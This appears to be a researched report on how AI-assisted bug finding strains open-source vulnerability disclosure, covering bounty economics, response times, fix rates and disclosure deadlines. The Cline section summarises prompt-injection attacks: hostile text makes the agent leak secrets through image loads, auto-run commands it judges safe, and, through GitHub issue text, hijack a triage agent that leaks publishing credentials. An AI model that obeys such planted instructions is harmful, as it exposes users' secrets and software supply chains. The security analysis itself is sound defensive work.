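Bug bounties began when finding a flaw took a skilled person many hours, and the money persuaded people to put in that time. AI has made finding flaws cheap. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labor, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

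The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund and HackerOne runs, had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% of payouts for finding flaws and 20% for supporting fixes. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the program paused new submissions in spring 2026, and that HackerOne said AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them.

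Making a reward depend on a merged patch is attractive because nobody gets paid for an invented flaw. Maintainers surveyed by Ayala and colleagues ranked extra financial incentives, such as rewards for fixes and bonuses for good reports, third among nine features they wanted. Linus Torvalds and Stenberg both ask people who find bugs with AI to send a patch too. Stenberg says that even an imperfect patch helps the team understand the problem.

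But a patch may not save the maintainers much time. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. The Netty maintainer in Microsoft's pilot said fixing was the bottleneck, but Microsoft's staff had already checked the findings they sent to maintainers in the pilot. Rewards for fixes are therefore likely to help most after someone has filtered the reports.

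Patches can also be wrong. In the OSS Scanner batch, the fix suggested in the one completely mistaken finding would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about into curl's correct code. If outsiders were paid for each merged patch, maintainers would have more such code to review and more people pressing them to accept it. For agent tooling, a patch reward would also exclude prompt injection that crosses no boundary, because the maintainers have no code to fix.

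Paying maintainers would address the workload more directly. Huntr paid them for fixes, but its guidelines offered nothing for time spent showing that a report was wrong. Companies that depend on the software could fund that work through support contracts, which curl sells. During the July pause, curl kept supporting its paying customers. Stenberg thought this might give worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

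## How quickly do projects respond, and what happens when they do not?

Four intervals measure how quickly a project handled a report: the time from the day it was sent to the first reply from a person, to the decision on whether the flaw is valid, to the fix, and to the public notice. Outsiders can usually date the fix and the notice, because releases and advisories are dated. They rarely know when a private report arrived or when anyone answered it, unless the reporter or the project publishes a timeline, as three reporters did for Cline, the company-backed coding agent.

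### Three reports to Cline

Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported several flaws to Cline through GitHub on May 29, 2025. His Embrace The Red blog post *Cline* describes one of them, in which Cline's chat window loaded images from any website, so an attacker could use hostile text to steal a user's secrets. After 35 days with no sign of triage, he opened a public issue to point out that nobody was looking at security reports. Someone closed it the same day, but nobody discussed the flaws with him. He published the post more than 90 days after his report and left out the core of his demonstration because the attack still worked.

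The maintainers could have fixed this flaw in ordinary code. Rehberger suggested blocking images from untrusted sites or asking the user before loading them. Microsoft had promptly fixed a similar problem in Copilot Chat.

On August 27, 2025, the 90th day after Rehberger's report, the security company Mindgard reported four more flaws in Cline that it had found within two days. According to Mindgard's *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025), three were critical. By default, Cline ran commands without the user's approval if the model judged them safe enough, so hostile text that steered the model could also steer that judgment.

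GitHub gave the reports identifiers and Cline's support system issued a ticket number on the same day, but three emails over the next seven weeks got no answer. On October 28, Mindgard asked on LinkedIn whether anyone had a direct contact at Cline. The company's vice president of engineering replied the next day, 63 days after the report. He said that Cline had dealt with the minor flaw, which revealed a model's name, and would update its documentation about the others, but he did not promise any code changes.

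Two days later, Mindgard repeated its attacks on the current version and they failed, because the model no longer followed the hostile instructions. Mindgard didn't know what had changed and warned that variations might still work, so October 31 is at best an approximate date for a fix. Mindgard published its post on November 18, and the advisories on GitHub were still private when it updated the post on December 9.

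The third report was about how Cline ran its own project. On December 21, 2025, the maintainers set up an AI agent to triage public GitHub issues. The researcher Adnan Khan, author of *Clinejection*, found that anyone with a GitHub account could hijack this agent through the text of an issue and from there steal the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. He reported this on January 1, 2026, through GitHub and to the email address on Cline's security page. Over the following weeks he contacted a developer and the chief executive and emailed again, but received only a ticket number.

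Khan published on February 9. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), within 30 minutes the company removed the vulnerable automation and began replacing its credentials. It first replied to Khan the next day. On February 11, it told him that it had replaced every publishing credential, and it called its response time "unacceptable".

### The unauthorized release

One stolen credential still worked because Cline had deleted the wrong token when it tried to cancel the one for npm, the registry from which people install its command-line program. Cline then checked npm's list of the organization's tokens and found it empty, but the list didn't show the exposed token. On February 10, Khan had also forwarded a message from an anonymous person who claimed to have working credentials.

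At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the program. According to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's advisory, the only change was that the new version also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but whoever held the token could have distributed anything. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the release affected people who installed the program within a period of about eight hours. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

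*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that automated monitoring by StepSecurity, an outside company, flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 UTC, nearly eight hours after the bad one, and then canceled the correct token. It told Khan about its advisory the same day, although GitLab dates the advisory to February 19.

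The token was probably stolen while Khan's report sat unread, before he published the attack. He had found signs that someone tampered with Cline's release process between January 31 and February 3, about a week before his post. Cline also shut the automation down within 30 minutes of the post, so a thief would have had very little time to use it. Khan described the attack in detail while it still worked, and he could have warned users with less detail, as Rehberger did. It is unclear whether Cline would have acted as quickly on a vaguer post.

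### Does volunteer labor explain the delay?

Cline announced $32 million in investment and now counts 11 million users, so it could afford to pay someone to read security reports. All three reports got stuck before anyone had judged them, and the 30-minute response in February suggests that the staff could act once they knew about a problem. Cline seems to have had nobody assigned to watch the inbox. The company hasn't said how many other reports were in it, so worthless ones may have hidden these three.

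Other companies have been slow too. LangFlow, which IBM owns, took 66 days to directly acknowledge OX Security's report. In December 2025, Mindgard reported a flaw in Cursor, a closed commercial editor, that let code run as soon as a user opened a project. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* says that Cursor first responded publicly more than six months later, after Mindgard had published the details. Mindgard sells AI security testing and is describing its own disputes, but the Cline dates agree with what Cline later admitted to Khan.

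These cases show that having paid staff doesn't guarantee a reply. Finding out whether volunteers answer as quickly as employees would require a comparison of many projects. A shortage of volunteers explains slow fixes better than slow acknowledgments, because acknowledging a report takes minutes, while writing and testing a fix can take days that a person with another job doesn't have.

Cline promised faster triage in its February message. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now directs reporters to a disclosure program but doesn't commit to response times. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44211* describes a later flaw that became public with no patch available, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59723* (2026) describes one from July that Cline had already fixed. Neither record gives the date the report arrived, so they can't show whether Cline became faster.

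### A faster response at OpenClaw

Researchers tend to publish detailed timelines when they are unhappy with a project, so well-handled reports are harder to date. For CVE-2026-25253, an OpenClaw flaw involving a crafted link, the available dates give only a maximum response time. Researchers found the flaw in January 2026, and version 2026.1.29 fixed it. If that version came out on the date in its name, OpenClaw took at most 28 days to reply, decide what to do and release a fix. Records date the public notice between January 30 and February 3.

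| Days from report to | Rehberger, Cline | Mindgard, Cline | Khan, Cline | CVE-2026-25253, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | None in 90 | 63 | 40 | At most 28 |
| Decision | None in 90 | 63 | 39 | At most 28 |
| Fix | None in 90 | About 65 | 39, or 47 for the npm token | At most 28 |
| Public notice | More than 90, by the reporter | 83, by the reporter | 39, by the reporter | At most 33, after the fix |

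The true figures for OpenClaw may be much lower, because the researchers could have found the flaw late in the month. Unlike Rehberger's and Khan's readers, OpenClaw's users could also install a fixed version when they heard about the flaw.

### How many reports lead to a fix?

A few timelines can't show what usually happens. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review of how AI systems find, test and fix vulnerabilities, has the widest collection of figures. It gathers the published results of programs that send reports to software owners and sorts them by how the reports arrive. None of the programs gives separate figures for agent tooling.

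| Program | What it is | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Google's automated testing, built into projects' own work | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero | Google team that hunts for unknown flaws | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Google's AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | AI system, curated reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot | Automated tester for the Linux kernel, bulk reports | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
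| Patch the Planet | OpenAI's program, bulk reports | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed | AI findings that an outside firm checked | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, direct | AI findings sent without that check | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW | AI agent reporting to bounty programs | 1,060 | 12% |

Outside maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of reports when they were sent small numbers of carefully selected ones, but only 5% to 26% when reports were sent in bulk. Microsoft's hand-checked MDASH reports fit the pattern, with 56% fixed by mid-November. Bulk reports also had low repair rates before AI tools, as the syzbot figures from 2019 to 2023 show.

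The gap doesn't prove that sending reports in bulk causes maintainers to ignore them. The programs test different software, and their findings differ in severity and validity, so Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to delivery alone. Most of the figures are also running totals, which count a report from last week as unfixed in the same way as one from last spring. This may matter most for Anthropic's direct reports, because its OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them, was still news in October 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Some of the unfixed reports must also be wrong or harmless, as most of curl's batch from that scanner were.

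The review used two sources to measure how long fixes take. The first was the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to the companies that make the software. The review sampled 1,417 of its advisories and looked at the flaws that companies had fixed. From 2016 to 2026, the yearly median wait for a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days. The median reached 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 cases. Fixes come faster for Google's Chrome browser, the second source. Its median for reports from outsiders was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Fixes for reports that named an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days.

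Both have therefore kept up their pace in a year when the number of new CVE records more than doubled. That is encouraging for large software makers with paid security teams, but it is little evidence of how quickly a volunteer with an agent project would respond. Companies also know that the Zero Day Initiative publishes after 120 days. The medians all fall just short of that limit, perhaps because companies tend to use most of the time they are given, though the work may simply take that long.

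### MCP servers without a contact

Small agent projects are better represented in *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet. Working alone, Padilla confirmed 640 servers during July 2026, ran security tests on 414 of them and checked the strongest findings by hand. He wrote GitHub advisories for 68 flaws and gave each maintainer 90 days before publication. When he wrote the paper, 19 of the advisories were public and 49 were still private.

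Padilla published each of the 19 advisories either after the maintainer had acknowledged the flaw or when the 90 days ran out, so not all of them represent fixes. Most probably followed a reply, because he produced them over about ten weeks, which is less than 90 days. He hasn't published response rates yet, but his early impression is that some maintainers acknowledge and patch a flaw within 24 hours, others stay silent for weeks, and some have abandoned code that is still running in public.

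Many of these developers had no security policy or contact address, so Padilla sometimes had to open a public issue to reach them. Segal and colleagues studied a broader set of projects and found that 69.3% of the repositories that had published an advisory through GitHub's own system had a security policy, compared with 39.5% of the others.

It is also hard to tell when a server was fixed. Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. A server that disappears may have been repaired, moved to a new address with the same flaw, or switched off by a developer who had finished experimenting. An outsider can't tell which of these happened, and a maintainer may no longer be running the server by the time the report arrives.

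### The wait after publication

After maintainers publish an advisory, users may still have to wait for GitHub to review it before they get an automatic alert. Segal and colleagues measured that delay in their study of GitHub's pipeline. They measured from the date of publication, so a project that left a report unread for a year could still appear to respond quickly.

From June 2022 to August 2025, GitHub reviewed 95.4% of advisories from repositories on GitHub within five days of publication, compared with 78.2% of those that arrived through the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The median time from patch release to review was about two days for repository advisories and 28 days for those from NVD. A maintainer who publishes on GitHub can therefore shorten the time during which a fix exists but many users don't know they need it.

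The researchers also described the process as a queue. In their model, 3.413 advisories arrive per day and GitHub can review 3.433. With random arrivals, the average wait in such a queue is one divided by the difference between those rates, or about 50 days. Advisories that go to NVD first spend another 167 days on the way, on average. Since 47.4% of them take that route, the overall average is

50 + 0.474 × 167 ≈ 129 days from patch to review.

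If only 10% went through NVD first, the average would fall to about 67 days. These averages are far above the medians because some advisories waited for years. Segal and colleagues chose the rates to match the delays they had observed, so the model can't be used to prove why the delays occurred. But it does show that the process had little spare capacity, since a 1% rise in arrivals would push them above the reviewing rate and the queue would keep growing. GitHub did fall behind in May 2026, when the number of advisories was rising much faster than that.

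### The reports nobody can count

All these figures leave out private reports that maintainers rejected or never answered. The Zero Day Initiative's median covers only flaws that companies fixed. OpenClaw's totals include reports it closed, but not how long each reporter waited. If nobody reads a private report and the reporter gives up, the report never appears in the public record.

Leaving out unanswered reports makes projects look faster than they are. The two replies that Cline's reporters received took an average of about 52 days, but that average excludes Rehberger, who had waited more than 90 days without a reply. A fair measure would count his wait as "at least 90 days". A project could publish its quarterly number of reports, median time to first reply, and number of reports still waiting without revealing any flaw. GitHub has the dates for every private report on its site and could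 calculate the same numbers across projects.

### Is a 90-day deadline too long?

Reporters commonly give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. This is reasonable if nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year, or roughly 1.4% in 90 days. AI tools have made that assumption doubtful. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now want people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

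Two of the largest reporters are shortening their deadlines. Google's Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026) in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. Anthropic announced its own change in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which Zorz (2026) attributes to rediscovery in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* contains the new terms, and IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) compares them with the old ones.

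| Anthropic's terms as a reporter | Until the end of 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Deadline for flaws under active attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Silence before it contacts an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

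Cline's case supports a shorter deadline. Under a 90-day deadline, Khan would have stayed quiet until April 1. Under Anthropic's new terms, he would have contacted a coordinator around January 16 and published on January 31, the earliest date for which he later found signs of tampering. An attacker apparently knew about the flaw, in which case keeping it secret longer did not protect users.

Reporters can also argue that a project with a new release every day or two doesn't need three months to deliver a patch. OpenClaw and Cline can release a fix to users within hours. Their code also changes so quickly that a report may describe lines that no longer exist by the time someone reads it, which is a reason to handle reports early.

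For maintainers, releasing a fix is usually the quick part, and frequent releases don't make it faster to assess a report. Even Chrome, which has a paid team, would miss a 30-day deadline for more than half of the outside reports it fixes, judging by its 2026 median. A sole maintainer also takes holidays and gets ill. curl's team stopped taking reports for July 2026, a break about as long as Anthropic's entire new deadline.

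The number of reports makes this worse. A project with OpenClaw's workload of 12 reports a day would have about 350 deadlines running at any time if every reporter allowed 30 days. Anthropic says it won't send large volumes to one project without first trying to agree on a pace, but this binds only Anthropic. In November 2026, maintainers had not yet fixed 1,407 of Anthropic's reviewed findings. IT之家 reports that serious flaws already past the old deadline get 30 more days, and that from January 1 Anthropic will publish those still unfixed after that extension. The published figures don't show how many that will be.

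Some flaws in agent tooling don't fit any fixed disclosure period. A change to the MCP specification may require work in ten SDKs, and Anthropic will negotiate longer schedules for flaws that require changes to a technical specification. Prompt injection that crosses no security boundary will still have no patch when the period ends. The deadline can only determine when users hear about the risk, so delaying disclosure makes sense only if the maintainers are preparing a safer default or a warning.

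Holding back the details after a patch also protects open-source users less than it seems to, because anyone can read the change that fixed the flaw. Lbath and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned public browser patches into working attacks within hours. Records of real attacks don't yet show exploitation getting faster. For flaws that attackers exploited soon after disclosure, the median time from the CVE record to a listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities has stayed between two and five days since 2022.

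A separate, short deadline for the first reply would address what went wrong at Cline without requiring volunteers to produce patches in a month. Anthropic's terms partly work this way. A maintainer who is engaged and making progress can ask for another 14 days, but an outside coordinator gets involved after 15 days without a reply. A sole maintainer who can't fix a flaw in time is therefore better off replying with a realistic date than waiting until the patch is ready.
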